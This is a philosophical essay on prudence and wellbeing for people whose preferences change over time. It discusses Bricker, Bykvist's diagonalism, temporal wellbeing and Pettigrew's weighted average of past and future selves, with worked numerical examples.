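Bricker pictures a person's possibilities as a tree that branches wherever they could have acted differently. Each path from birth to death is a life they could have led. For simplicity, he leaves out chance, so the person's choices alone determine which path they follow. They live an ideally prudent life if no other path would have been better for them.

To compare the paths, he needs to know how much the person values each life, and this may change between the ages of twenty and sixty. He assumes that we can put numbers on these values and that the numbers mean the same thing at different ages. If A and B are two lives the person could lead, the timeless utility of B for the person who leads A is:

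U(A, B) = (sum of the values the person gives B at each time in life A) ÷ (length of life A)

In an attitude grid, U(A, B) is the number in row A and column B. Each number on the diagonal, such as U(A, A), is the value of a life to the person who leads it.

Bricker divides by the length of the life because a sum of yearly values can favor a longer life that the person never prefers. Suppose a man learns, after a successful career, that he has an incurable cancer. He can live through a final year of mental and physical decline, or end his life now. He has always thought, and always will think, that such a year has no value. He would live 51 years in the first case and 50 in the second, and in every year of either life he values the longer life at 100 and the shorter one at 101. The yearly values add up to 51 × 100 = 5,100 for the longer life and 50 × 101 = 5,050 for the shorter one. The longer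 life has the higher sum because its last year adds another 100 points, mostly for things he achieved earlier. The averages are 100 and 101, which match his own ranking. Averaging does not count against a life for being long, since the longer life would have come out ahead if he had valued it at 102.

### Comparing along a row or along the diagonal

Bricker informally describes prudence as satisfying your preferences as fully as you can. This is ambiguous when your preferences depend on what you do. On what he calls Analysis 1, you were prudent if you value your own life at least as much as any other life you could have led, so U(A, A) ≥ U(A, B) for every B. These numbers all come from a single row of the grid. On Analysis 2, you were prudent if you value your own life at least as much as each of your other possible selves would have valued *theirs*, so U(A, A) ≥ U(B, B) for every B. These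 numbers lie on the diagonal.

The difference matters in the case of the slave pill, which enslaves a man and makes him prefer whatever happens. Suppose that as a slave he values his life at −10 and the free life he gave up at −20, while as a free man he would have valued his life at 30. The slave was ideally prudent on Analysis 1, because −10 is higher than −20, but not on Analysis 2, because −10 is lower than 30. Bricker adds that a whole race of people might be born with this bias towards whatever happens. On Analysis 1, none of them could be imprudent, however miserable they made themselves.

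Analysis 2 can also require people to change their tastes. Bricker imagines a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and who would otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He dislikes the idea of country living, and would go on disliking it as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer cattle to car horns and rodeos to symphonies, and would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a driver. On Analysis 1, if he stays in New York and drives the taxi, he was prudent to stay. On Analysis 2, he should go to Wyoming, whatever he would have thought of it if he had never gone. Bricker's verdict seems right, at least if the man is choosing for his own good and the forecast is reliable.

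Most choices settle only part of a life, so Bricker also needs a rule for single acts. He calls an act ideally prudent if it keeps open the best life still available, with each life judged by the preferences held in it. Following this rule could be a mistake for someone who will not follow through. Medical school may be the first step towards a student's best possible life, but if the student is going to drop out in the third year with large debts, a less ambitious choice would be better.

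### The complacency pill

The Wyoming case becomes more troubling if a drug changes the person's preferences. Bricker imagines a complacency pill, which makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with all the circumstances of their life from then on. A man who refuses the pill will always find this artificial contentment abhorrent. But if he takes it, he will value his life more, on average, than he would have valued his life without it. Analysis 2 therefore seems to require him to take it, for the same reason it required the philosopher to move to Wyoming.

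One way to avoid this is to let all the man's possible selves judge each of his possible lives. Most of them would presumably despise the drugged life, so it would score badly. Bricker calls this Analysis 0 and rejects it, because those selves would also judge the man's own life. They include selves who made every mistake he avoided, and some who never made the right choice. Bricker calls them "a pretty shabby lot" and sees no reason to care what they think.

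Bykvist gives a stronger argument against this proposal, because it works even if the other selves are perfectly sensible. Suppose someone could lead any of three lives, and has these attitudes to the first two:

| | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes in the first life** | 0 | 20 |
| **Attitudes in the second life** | 0 | 20 |
| **Attitudes in the third life** | 50 | 5 |

The person would be neutral about the first life and favour the second whichever of the two they led, so the second is surely better for them. Yet the columns add up to 50 for the first life and 45 for the second, which ranks the first higher. This result depends entirely on the preferences of a self who would lead neither life and is no better informed than the others.

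Bricker's own theory averages a person's values over time but does not add them up across possible lives. He accepts this asymmetry because he thinks what matters for a theory of prudence is that you are the same person over time, while the people you might have been are not parts of you in the same way.

He still has to answer the pill objection to Analysis 2. He replies that he would doubt whether the ever-contented person who resulted would be *him*, and whether the preferences the pill satisfied would be his. He says that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences is "tantamount to death". If so, someone who takes the pill is in effect killing himself, and Analysis 2 does not recommend taking it unless all his possible futures are so bleak that he would rather not exist.

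This explains why a sudden and total change is alarming, but small daily doses over ten years could produce the same contentment without a sharp break. Bricker suspects that personal identity comes in degrees, so he could say that the man gradually ceases to exist. But many people change this much over decades of ordinary life, and the philosopher in Wyoming may have changed a good deal too. It would also be odd if endless drugged contentment were bad only because the person enjoying it would no longer be the same man.

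### Two principles that cannot both be true

Bykvist reaches a comparison along the diagonal in a different way, starting from a contradiction. He again assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life and are equally rational, informed and autonomous. Here the attitudes are towards each life as a whole, and all the lives are equally long.

He then considers two principles that a preference theorist would find hard to deny. The first, the *favouring principle*, is that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while living it. The second, which he calls *Dominance*, is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. Dominance looks especially safe because it applies only when the selves in both lives agree on which life they prefer.

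His grid for the argument is abstract, but we can read it as a choice about marriage:

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes if married** | 0 | −2 |
| **Attitudes if single** | 8 | 6 |

You will be neutral about your life if you marry and favour it if you stay single. The favouring principle therefore implies that the single life is good for you and the married life is not. A life that is not good for you cannot be better for you than one that is, so the married life is not better. But the married life has the larger number in both rows, 0 against −2 and 8 against 6, so Dominance implies that it is better. Together, the two principles imply that the married life both is and is not better for you.

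The proof uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether each number is positive, negative or zero. It does not assume that we can measure one self's attitudes against another's, so a theorist cannot avoid the proof's conclusion by denying that the married and the single self are comparable.

Pettigrew's would-be parent, from the previous section, has the same pattern of preferences. But he would favour both lives, so his case does depend on comparing the strength of the two attitudes.

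### Keeping the rankings and dropping the rest

Many economists would give up the favouring principle, because on their approach only comparisons matter and calling a life good in itself adds nothing. They would keep Dominance and conclude that the married life is better. Bykvist finds this implausible, since you would be indifferent to that life and would favour the single one.

They could reply that the single self will regret not marrying, so he offers a case without regret. In one life you would value both lives at −20, and in the other you would value both at 20. Neither self prefers one life to the other, so a theorist who considers only rankings has to call the two equally good for you, even though you would detest one and love the other.

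Dominance can also lead in a circle when there are three options. Suppose you could lead life A, B or C, and would rank them as follows:

| Life you lead | Your ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

The selves who lead lives A and B both rank A above B, so A is better than B. Those who lead B and C both rank B above C, so B is better than C. Those who lead C and A both rank C above A, so C is better than A. Every self has a consistent ranking, but none of the lives is best, because each is worse than another.

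Majority voting can produce the same kind of circle, but here only the two selves who would lead a given pair of lives compare them, and they always agree. Bykvist grants that philosophers dispute whether "better than" could ever form a circle. But a measure of wellbeing that produces one is little use to someone trying to choose.

### Diagonalism and its price

Bykvist therefore keeps the favouring principle and gives up Dominance. On his view, the attitudes you would have while leading a life count only towards judging that life. Life A is better for you than life B if you would favour A when leading A more than you would favour B when leading B. It is also better if you would dislike A less than you would dislike B, favour A but be neutral about or dislike B, or be neutral about A but dislike B.

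This view settles the two cases that other theories could not handle. In one grid that Bykvist gives for the marriage case, the married self rates married life at −2 and single life at 0, while the single self rates them at 8 and 6. The view compares each self's rating of its own life, which is −2 for the married self and 6 for the single self, so you should stay single. You will wish you had married, but you will like your life, whereas you would have disliked married life if you had chosen it.

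In his grid for the career case, you would be neutral about the first career if you pursued it, and would favour the second at 8 if you pursued that one. The second is therefore better for you whichever you choose, so you no longer need to predict your choice before you can deliberate. If you would favour both, deciding which is better requires comparing how strongly two different selves favour their lives, which a later section discusses.

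A drawback of this view is that your preference between two lives does not determine which is better for you, even if you would have the same preference in both. In the grid that produced the contradiction, diagonalism ranks the single life above the married one, at 6 against 0, although you would prefer the married life whichever one you led. This is in tension with the principle of preference autonomy, which made preferences attractive in the first place. Bykvist can reply that the view still relies only on your own attitudes, since the 6 and the 0 measure your attitude to each life when you lead it, rather than your preference between the two.

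How serious this is probably depends on why both selves rank marriage higher. Suppose both think marriage is sacred. The married self gets no joy from the marriage but still thinks the single life would be worse, and the single self thinks a joyless marriage would be better than a happy single life. They may be right by their ideals, and the person may have good reason to marry, but it is still natural to say that the single life would go better *for the person*. If their preference has nothing to do with ideals, it is harder to explain why two informed selves would both prefer a life that one of them would enjoy and the other would not.

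Bricker's theory has a similar consequence for lives of different lengths. Suppose a man could die at forty or live to eighty. Until forty, he values the short life at 90 and the long one at 95. After forty, he values the short life at 50 and the long one at 80. He prefers the long life at every age. Yet the long life's timeless utility is the average of 95 and 80, or 87.5, which is less than the 90 he would have given the short life if he had died at forty. So Analysis 2 makes it prudent for him to die young, against a preference he has throughout both lives. Adding up the values would avoid this result but would bring back the problem of the man with cancer. Bykvist avoids the question by assuming that all the lives last equally long.

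Dennis McKerlie replied to Bykvist's 2006 paper in the same journal with *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007). He accepts the general form of Bykvist's solution, that if a choice will create one of two possible selves, it is prudent to create the one who will be better off. But he questions how much Bykvist draws from a case much like the one above, in which a man would hate his life if married and love it if single, but would prefer to be married either way. Bykvist thinks it obvious that the man should stay single. McKerlie suggests that Bykvist may be assuming that rankings have no weight at all against what a person favours or disfavours.

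Given McKerlie's point, you could agree that only the self who leads a life should judge it, and still think that this self is worse off for wanting another life more. The choice between hating your life and loving it does not settle whether that is so, because the difference is so large that giving disappointed preferences a little weight would not change which life is better. It could change which is better if you would like the two lives almost equally.

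### Whether regret makes a life worse

Bykvist considers several ways to make this allowance, all of which he credits to McKerlie or tests on McKerlie's behalf. The simplest starts with how much you favour your life and subtracts however much more you favour the best alternative. Suppose you would favour each of two lives at 5 while leading it. In the first you would favour the second at 2, and in the second you would favour the first at 10. The first life keeps its 5, and the second drops to 0 because you would regret missing the first, a result that looks reasonable.

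But the penalty depends on which alternatives we include. Suppose instead that, whichever of two lives you led, you would value the first at 0 and the second at 20. In the second, you would also dream of a third life that you would value at 100, though it may be impossible. The penalty is then 20 in the first life and 80 in the second, so their scores are −20 and −60. The second life is scored as bad for you, and much worse than the first, even though you would be glad to lead the second and neutral about the first.

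Regret can make a life worse. McKerlie's example is someone who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to their best ideas. Bykvist replies that the number on the diagonal measures the person's attitude to their whole life, including the regret. If they favour that life at 5, subtracting more for the regret would count it twice. His reply works if people's attitudes to their lives take in everything about those lives, as he assumes. Someone who rates their life highly without thinking about the book may not have such an attitude yet.

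A frustrated preference might make you worse off even if you feel no regret. But if a preference for one life over another is frustrated whenever you don't get the first, you have many frustrated preferences even when you lead the life you rank highest. For example, your preference for your second choice over your third is frustrated, because you didn't get your second choice. It would be absurd to say that this harms you. We could count only the lives you would rank above your own, but Bykvist thinks missing those is not bad in itself if it brings no unwanted feelings, because "the absence of a good does not make a bad".

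### Whether the view favours engineered contentment

Diagonalism implies that a life can easily be improved by changing only the person's attitude. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on this problem, describes a hypothetical minor operation that makes people want everything that actually happens. They then have no reason to change anything, and they sink into lethargy. The paper presents this as the end of a slippery slope. If we judge a change of desire by the desires a person has afterwards, it seems better to want things that are easy to get, such as time for woodworking rather than a trip to Mars. It would then be best to want what has already happened. The paper cites Bykvist's 2006 principle as similar to an early step on this slope.

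The opposite policy, judging every change by the desires a person has beforehand, makes nearly all changes look like mistakes, because someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to bring it about. By that standard, adults should have kept the desires they had as children. So a theorist who finds the machine repellent still has to explain why growing up is different.

Bykvist assumes that the attitudes are autonomous, which may rule out those a surgeon has implanted. That depends on the separate question of whether a preference's origin can disqualify it. Other philosophers have tried to resist the machine example without asking where the desires came from.

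Dale Dorsey gives a more ordinary example. Faith, a pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests to become one, or take a pill that replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be a pilot. On a simple desire theory, both options leave her equally well off, yet most people think she should take the tests. Dorsey answers that her reasons come from what she wants now, and that prudence gives her no reason for or against changing those desires.

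Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, objects that people sometimes have prudential reasons to change what they want. Someone who longs to be taller would be much better off if they could come to like their height. Someone with no musical talent but a gift for engineering has some reason to stop wanting to be a violinist. Yu thinks the description of Faith is incomplete, because Faith probably also wants to keep the desires that are central to who she is, to avoid artificial changes to her mind, and to live a meaningful life. The pill would frustrate these hidden desires, so it would not leave her equally well off.

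This is plausible about Faith, but it does not help diagonalism much. She has the hidden desires before she takes the pill, but she may not have them as the contented pilot. If she doesn't, they do not count when we ask only what the pilot thinks of her own life. Bricker's average would include them for the years before the pill, but would give them little weight if she took it young.

The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* also rules out this reply by assumption. It adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a happily married man who loves philosophy and mountain biking can take a pill that replaces all his desires. In the adapted version, after taking the pill, he abandons his family and friends and spends his days contentedly reading about science. The post assumes that taking the pill will give him more total satisfaction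 over his lifetime, even after counting every desire that the pill frustrates.

On the post's view, taking it still makes him worse off if he does not want to take it. If he refuses, the new desires will never exist, so he has not neglected them. The general principle, which goes back to Brian Barry, is that it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not to create new preferences in order to satisfy them. Dietz (2023) calls this reactive desire satisfactionism and argues that every way of formulating it has significant drawbacks.

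One problem with counting only existing tastes is that the philosopher in the Wyoming case should then drive a taxi, which he would not much enjoy, rather than move to a place he would come to love. The principle also needs an exception for harmful new desires. A pill that gave someone a lasting desire they could never satisfy would surely make them worse off, even if they had no prior view about it. But if we count the frustration of new desires, we need some reason not to count their satisfaction.

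*The Desire Machine* proposes to judge the desires themselves. A desire is fitting to the extent that its object is worth wanting, much as fear can be appropriate or inappropriate to its object. The more fitting a desire is, the more a person benefits from satisfying it. What is worth wanting can vary between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog, but not its owner, to want dog food. People who have been through the machine want injustice to continue and nothing to improve, so they benefit little from having their desires satisfied.

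This gives up the idea that a person's wellbeing depends only on their own attitudes, as the paper acknowledges. It also does not solve every case involving a pill. Being a good pilot is presumably as worthy of desire as being an astronaut, so the theory gives Faith no reason to prefer the tests.

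## Wellbeing at a time and wellbeing over a whole life

People sometimes get what they wanted after they have stopped wanting it. In *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, Dorsey (2011) imagines wanting in January 2010 to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he develops an aversion to the idea, but in 2012 circumstances force him to climb the mountain anyway. If it is good for people to get what they want, did the climb benefit him? If so, was he better off in 2010 or in 2012?

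If only pleasure is good for people, it is easy to say when someone benefits, because a pleasure benefits you while you feel it. Defenders of preference theories also have to say when someone benefits, since people often ask how someone is doing at a particular time. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, recalls Ronald Reagan asking American voters in 1980 whether they were better off than four years earlier. Voters couldn't answer that question using a theory that covers only wellbeing over a whole life.

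### When getting what you want does you good

The most natural answer is probably that you benefit when you get what you wanted. The philosopher H. E. Baber defends this view, and accepts that if a journal takes her paper after her death, she benefits on the day of the decision. Bradley finds such results absurd. On this view, if he wants people to visit Mars and they get there in 2400, things would be going well for him centuries after he died. Limiting the view to the living doesn't help much, because the view would still imply that Dorsey benefits in 2012 from a climb he hates. Preference theories are attractive largely because they don't count something as good for a person who is indifferent to it, a requirement that philosophers call the resonance constraint.

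Dorsey therefore holds that you benefit when you want the thing. On this view, the climb made him better off in 2010, and at every other time when he wanted to make it. Bruckner (2013), in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, reaches the same view by small steps. In one of his examples, Olivia wants throughout the day to work all day, and she does. She seems to benefit even in the morning, though whether she gets what she wants depends on the afternoon. Paul wants throughout the day to submit a paper by six, and he does. Bruckner thinks Paul also benefits in the morning. Bradley replies that in the morning Olivia is getting what she wants, while Paul is only going to get it.

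The view has the odd implication that later events can affect how well off someone was in the past. If a girl wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult, hardly anyone would say that this gave her a wonderful childhood, or that failing would have spoiled it. Bradley also describes a pianist, Kate, who practises hard all September and gives a superb concert at the end of the month. If the concert made her well off while she was practising, it is hard to see what she sacrificed.

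Dorsey answers that Kate gave up evenings with friends, which she also wanted. Whether September was worse for her overall depends on whether she wanted those evenings more than she wanted the concert to succeed. He thinks anyone who still objects must be relying on how tedious the practice felt, and preference theorists have already denied that only experiences count.

But one can reject Dorsey's view without holding that only experiences matter to wellbeing. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that a person's current wellbeing may depend on facts they never experience and still depend only on the present. If someone died while still working, we don't say that they fared worse and worse towards the end because they kept acquiring ambitions that death would frustrate.

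### Wanting it while you have it

Bradley concludes that preference theorists should say things go well for you at a time only if you want something to be true then and it is true then. Chris Heathwood's 2005 version adds that if you never want something while it is true, you don't benefit from it at all. Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, also requires you to be aware that you are getting what you want.

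Dorsey objects that preference theorists let events far away in space benefit people, so they have no good reason to exclude events far away in time. Bradley replies that if you want to know how things are going now, it isn't arbitrary to consider only what is happening now. By contrast, nobody asks how well off they are *here*. This is a good reason not to count a future success towards today's wellbeing, but it doesn't show that the success never benefits you. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, similarly separates the question of when you benefit from whether a gap in time prevents you from benefiting.

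Bradley admits that his answer has a strange result. Suppose you are stranded in Antarctica and don't know what month it is. You want the Yankees to win the World Series, and they win it in October. His view implies that their win makes you better off now if it is October, but not if it is September or November. He suspects that enjoying something, rather than wanting it, makes a time go well. Accepting this would mean giving up the preference theory.

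Choo proposes that you benefit while you have a desire, but only if what you want is happening or has already happened. Helen loved karaoke at university and didn't care how well she sang. At fifty she takes singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did sing well, she benefits at fifty. Gary wants to live in Japan when he is twenty-one. He loses all interest by his late twenties, and goes there at thirty because his company sends him. Choo thinks Gary doesn't benefit at all, even if at twenty-one he wanted to live there regardless of whether he would still want to later.

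Choo reports that not everyone shares both intuitions. Gary's case also seems to be weak evidence about desires for the future in general. People usually want to live somewhere because they expect to like it, so it takes some effort to imagine that Gary wanted to live in Japan even if he later lost interest.

One could also say that Gary benefits, but at no particular time. Dorsey thinks this would leave too many benefits without a date, and Choo finds it odd that wanting something and getting it should both have dates when the benefit has none. Purves's *Desire satisfaction, death, and time* (2020) suggests that some benefits belong to two separate times taken together, much as a class can meet on Mondays and Fridays. These proposals are easier to accept if a theory measures periods and whole lives differently, as Bykvist's does.

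### Judging each period by the person living it

In his 2022 paper, Bykvist applies diagonalism to the periods of a single life, so that only your attitude to a period while you are living it counts towards how good it is for you. With the numbers in his grid for Nagel's case, both periods are good for you and youth is better. With other numbers, old age could be better, but the verdict does not change as you get older.

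The view also works when a person has no opinion about other times in their life. A small child may be unable to imagine adult life, and a very old person may have forgotten childhood, but each still has an attitude to the life they are living.

Bykvist's main argument appeals to the resonance constraint. If a period leaves you cold the whole time you are living it, it can't be good for you, whatever you thought of it before or think of it afterwards. He tests this on a case where both selves prefer a period that the person hated while it lasted:

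| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes in the first period** | −2 | −4 |
| **Attitudes in the second period** | 4 | 2 |

We could imagine a recruit who hates the army but expects to hate civilian life even more. Once he is a civilian he likes his life, though he now looks back on the army as the better time. He prefers the army years at both times, but diagonalism ranks his civilian life higher, at 2 against −2. This seems right. Otherwise his life would have got worse for him when he went from hating it to liking it. (A rule that always follows such shared preferences can also lead in a circle, as it does between possible lives.)

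Bykvist needs more than the resonance constraint to establish diagonalism. The constraint implies that a period can be good for you only if you favour it at the time, but it leaves open whether your attitudes to other times could make a period you favour better or worse. To exclude these attitudes, he needs to show that they count somewhere else.

### Hopes for the future and second thoughts about the past

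He describes three lives in which such attitudes clearly matter. Someone grows up in hardship and hates it, but hopes for a fulfilling future and gets one. An author finishes a great work and wants it published, then falls into a coma and has no attitudes at all while somebody else gets it published. A depressed artist can't value her successful life at the time, but appreciates her achievements when she is older.

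| | Early attitude to early period | Early attitude to later period | Later attitude to early period | Later attitude to later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard childhood** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Manuscript** | 1 | 2 | none | none |
| **Depressed artist** | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we count the child's fulfilled hope towards the childhood, the 2 outweighs the −1 and a miserable childhood counts as a good one. If we count the author's wish towards the time of publication, the time in the coma scores 2 and the time spent writing the book only 1. If we count the artist's later appreciation towards her early years, it cancels out the depression.

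Bykvist's solution is that your attitudes to the present determine your temporal wellbeing, while satisfied attitudes to other times add only to your lifetime wellbeing. On this view, the childhood was as bad as it seemed, but the life as a whole is better because the person finally got what they had hoped for. The publication makes the author's life as a whole better without making any part of it better, and the artist's life is better because she came to value her work.

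This fits Bykvist's view that the good thing about a satisfied preference is the combination of the wanting and the thing wanted, not either one alone. If you hope for something at ten and get it at forty, that combination does not exist at either age. Bykvist allows either that the combination has no date or that it belongs to the two times together, which is close to Purves's view.

Ben Bramble denies that temporal wellbeing exists. He argues that if a good day and the life containing it both mattered in their own right, we would be counting the same good twice. Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, replies that days and lives both get their value from more basic goods, such as pleasures, and that we count each of these only once. He adds that a basic good could extend over a long time. A fulfilled hope could then be part of a life without being part of any single day,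 as Bykvist's account requires.

Velleman raises a different doubt, about whether satisfying an old desire is what improves a life. He compares two lives that each include ten years of marital strife. In one the marriage recovers, and in the other you divorce and soon remarry happily. Suppose that during those years you wanted equally to save the marriage and to start again with someone else, but only worked at saving it. Each ending then satisfies one desire and frustrates the other. Velleman still thinks the first life is better, because it rewards your efforts.

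If he is right, Bykvist can't give all satisfied attitudes to other times the same weight. Bykvist leaves the weights open, but suggests they may depend on how long you had the attitude, how you came to have it, how closely connected your earlier and later selves are, and whether what you wanted was objectively valuable. He could add effort to this list.

### "Better for" and "better off"

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, a reply in the same journal, argues that Bykvist conflates two questions and that diagonalism answers neither. Her example is a watch and a ring that you own all your life. You value the watch at 10 and the ring at −5 when you are young, and at −3 and 7 when you are old. One question is how well your possessions satisfy you while you are young, and the answer is 10 − 5 = 5. The other is how good the watch is for you over your whole life, and the answer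 is 10 − 3 = 7.

It is easy to keep these questions apart for a watch. It is harder for a period of your life, because a period is both something you have attitudes to and a time when you have attitudes. Moreno uses the same numbers for Nagel's case:

| | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| **How well off you are then** (sum of the row) | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| **How good the period is for you** (sum of the column) | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |
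| **Diagonalism** | 10 | 7 |

Both of her measures add up to 9 over the whole life, so temporal wellbeing has a simple relation to lifetime wellbeing. (Dorsey had already distinguished what makes a time valuable from how well off someone is at that time.)

The distinction gives Moreno an answer to Bykvist's counterexamples. In one of them, your early attitudes to the first and second periods are −2 and 2, and your later attitudes to them are −4 and 4. The attitudes you hold in each period add up to 0, so by that measure your life has not improved, even though you went from disliking it to liking it. Moreno accepts that you are no better off in the second period, but says that the second period is better *for* you, because your early and later attitudes to it add up to 6, while those to the first add up to −6.

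Moreno suspects that any remaining intuition in favour of Bykvist's view comes from misreading the numbers. A young person who loves grapes, but knows they will dislike them when old, may still give a high value to having grapes in old age. They are probably imagining eating the grapes now, and don't much care what they eat at seventy. Moreno calls such attitudes counterfactual, and agrees that they should not count. If all your attitudes to other times are of this kind, only the diagonal matters. But if a young person does care how their old age goes, she sees no reason to leave this out when judging how well off they are in youth.

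Moreno is probably right that many apparent conflicts are like the grapes case. The hard childhood case is different, because the child really does want a better future. Both rows for that case contain −1 and 2, so on her measure the person is just as well off in the miserable childhood as in the fulfilling adulthood. She can add that the adulthood is better for them, at 4 against −2. But when people ask whether someone is better off than they used to be, they are asking how the person is doing, and her measure implies the wrong answer here, "no".

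Moreno defends such results by imagining a young self for whom the hope of better times made life worth living. But any comfort a child takes from hope is just as great if the better times never come, and her measure counts the hope's fulfilment rather than the comfort. On her measure, if two children have equally miserable days and the same hopes, the one whose hopes will come true thirty years later is already better off. Bykvist can count the comfort itself towards the child's wellbeing, as long as the child cares about feeling it.

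Her practical examples have similar trouble. She imagines wanting to visit someone when they are worst off, to comfort them, and would pick the period whose row has the lowest sum. But that could be a happy year in which the person made plans that all failed much later, and they wouldn't need comfort yet.

She also considers whether to create a person with an extra period in their life, and says that the extra period changes lifetime wellbeing by exactly the sum of the new column. This is not true in general, because the extra period brings an extra self with attitudes to the rest of the life. Suppose a life has a single period, which the person values at 5. We add a second period, which the early self values at 1 and the later self at 2, but the later self values the first period at −4. The new column adds up to 3, but the total for the life falls from 5 to 4.

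So Bykvist has the better account of how well off someone is at a particular time. Moreno's other measure does capture some things people say, such as that the year of publication was a great year for the author, although he spent it in a coma. But that remark is about how much the year contributed to his life as a whole, and Bykvist already counts the publication towards his lifetime wellbeing.

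It is less clear how much such attitudes should add to a life. Moreno's simple total gives them a great deal of influence, because if we divide a life into ten periods, ninety of the grid's hundred numbers are attitudes to other times. She accepts that when making decisions, it may also matter how far a person identifies with the values they hold at other times, a factor she takes from Pettigrew.

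## The view that all of a person's selves are averaged

Moreno's idea that people identify more with some of their selves than with others comes from a theory of choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. He argues that because the present self decides for the whole group, it should go by a weighted average of what all the selves value.

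### How the average works

Pettigrew describes each possible outcome of a choice in enough detail to include what you would value at every time in it. Each self who exists in an outcome gives it a number, or utility, for how much that self values it as a whole. Each self also has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights within an outcome add up to 1. If an outcome contains selves 1 to n, with weights w and utilities u, its value is:

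w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If you don't know which outcome an option will lead to, you multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results. You should then choose the option with the highest total.

Only the selves who exist in an outcome help to evaluate it, so the preferences of the parent you might become don't count when evaluating the childless life. If every moment of a life has equal weight, the formula gives Bricker's timeless utility. Pettigrew differs from Bricker mainly by allowing unequal weights.

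Suppose you are deciding whether to have a child, and for simplicity count only one present and one future self in each outcome:

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| **Present self** | 10 | 4 |
| **Future self in that life** | 8 | 12 |

If the present self has weight w in both outcomes, the childless life is worth 10w + 8(1 − w), or 8 + 2w, and life as a parent is worth 4w + 12(1 − w), or 12 − 8w. Both come to 8.8 at w = 0.4. Staying childless is the better choice if w is larger than that, and having the child is better if w is smaller. For example, at w = 0.5 the childless life is worth 9 and life as a parent 8, while at w = 0.3 they are worth 8.6 and 9.6.

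Two of the earlier views are extreme cases of this one. When w is 1, only your present preferences count, and when w is 0, the theory compares only what each future self thinks of its own life.

The averaging view handles uncertainty about your future values by weighting each possible value by its probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that you would come to value parenthood at only 2 instead of 12. The future self's expected value for it is then 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8. With a weight of 0.3 on the present self, parenthood falls from 9.6 to 6.8, and the childless life scores higher. Pettigrew uses this method to answer Paul's objection that you cannot know beforehand what parenthood will be like for you. Paul replies that if you take the probabilities from statistics about other parents, you are deferring to other people's values and the choice is not authentically yours. Pettigrew answers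 that limited evidence usually justifies more than one set of probabilities, and you may choose by any of them.

### Three ways to avoid averaging

Some theorists deny that a person's basic values change at all. On this view, someone who comes to like caviar wanted to enjoy their food all along, and only the source of the enjoyment has changed. Pettigrew accepts this for tastes in food but doubts that it applies to deeper changes. One of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between the police and a job in conservation, and knows that police work would make her value conformity more and self-direction less. It is hard to name one thing she would want throughout.

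Judging each moment of a person's life by what she prefers at that moment has odd results. Chinara longs to have written a novel, but she does not care for writing and knows she will lose interest in the achievement once the book is finished. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so on this view she should not write the novel. Pettigrew thinks she could rationally write it. The view also makes it too easy to abandon your values, since it implies that you should adopt new ones whenever the world would satisfy them a little better.

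A second proposal, close to one by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, appeals to preferences about preferences. Someone who does not want to be a parent may still wish they did. But a new parent may also come to approve of their new preferences, and then the preferences about preferences conflict too. Pettigrew also sees no reason to give them priority. Someone with two conflicting beliefs can give up either one, and someone who dislikes their own tastes could likewise give up the dislike rather than the tastes.

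Strohmaier (2021) suggests in a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves* that readers may think higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages the book gives them, especially since they reappear in a later chapter. That seems fair, because higher-order preferences could be relevant without being decisive. If you wish you were someone who loved family life, you have some reason to give more weight to a future self who does.

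The third proposal is that there is one correct set of values and that people's preferences reflect their beliefs about it. On this view, when your preferences change, you have changed your mind about what is valuable, and you should go by your best present judgment. This requires a fact about whether playing in a band is better than studying physics and, if so, by exactly how much. Pettigrew finds it very implausible that there is such a fact, though he does not deny that some things are objectively better than others.

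He does think beliefs work in this way, which is why he averages the selves' values but not their beliefs. If you choose for a group using only your own values, the others can complain of unfairness, but they can't if you use your own beliefs after learning what they think, because everyone was trying to get at the truth.

### Why a weighted average

A group with conflicting values needs some way to combine them. Pettigrew does not simply combine the members' verdicts on each option, because members may favour the same option for incompatible reasons. For example, Maura and Noni both want to see a film called *Washington*. Maura thinks it is probably about the president, and Noni thinks it is probably a political drama set in the city. Each is 75% confident, and values the film they expect at 3 and the other at −5. Going therefore has an expected value of 1 for each of them, compared with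 0 for staying at home. But whichever film it is, one of them will value it at 3 and the other at −5, an average of −1. If we average their utilities for each film, they should stay at home.

This example also shows a weakness of averaging utilities, which is that the verdict depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", each of them values it at 1, the average is 1, and they should go. Pettigrew admits that this objection, which comes from Hild, applies to his own theory. He replies that one level of description is privileged, so only the verdict at that level counts.

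His argument for weighted averages starts from the idea that a compromise should not be further from the members' values than it has to be. Suppose three friends value two ways of spending the evening like this:

| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | First compromise | Second compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cinema** | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Darts** | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

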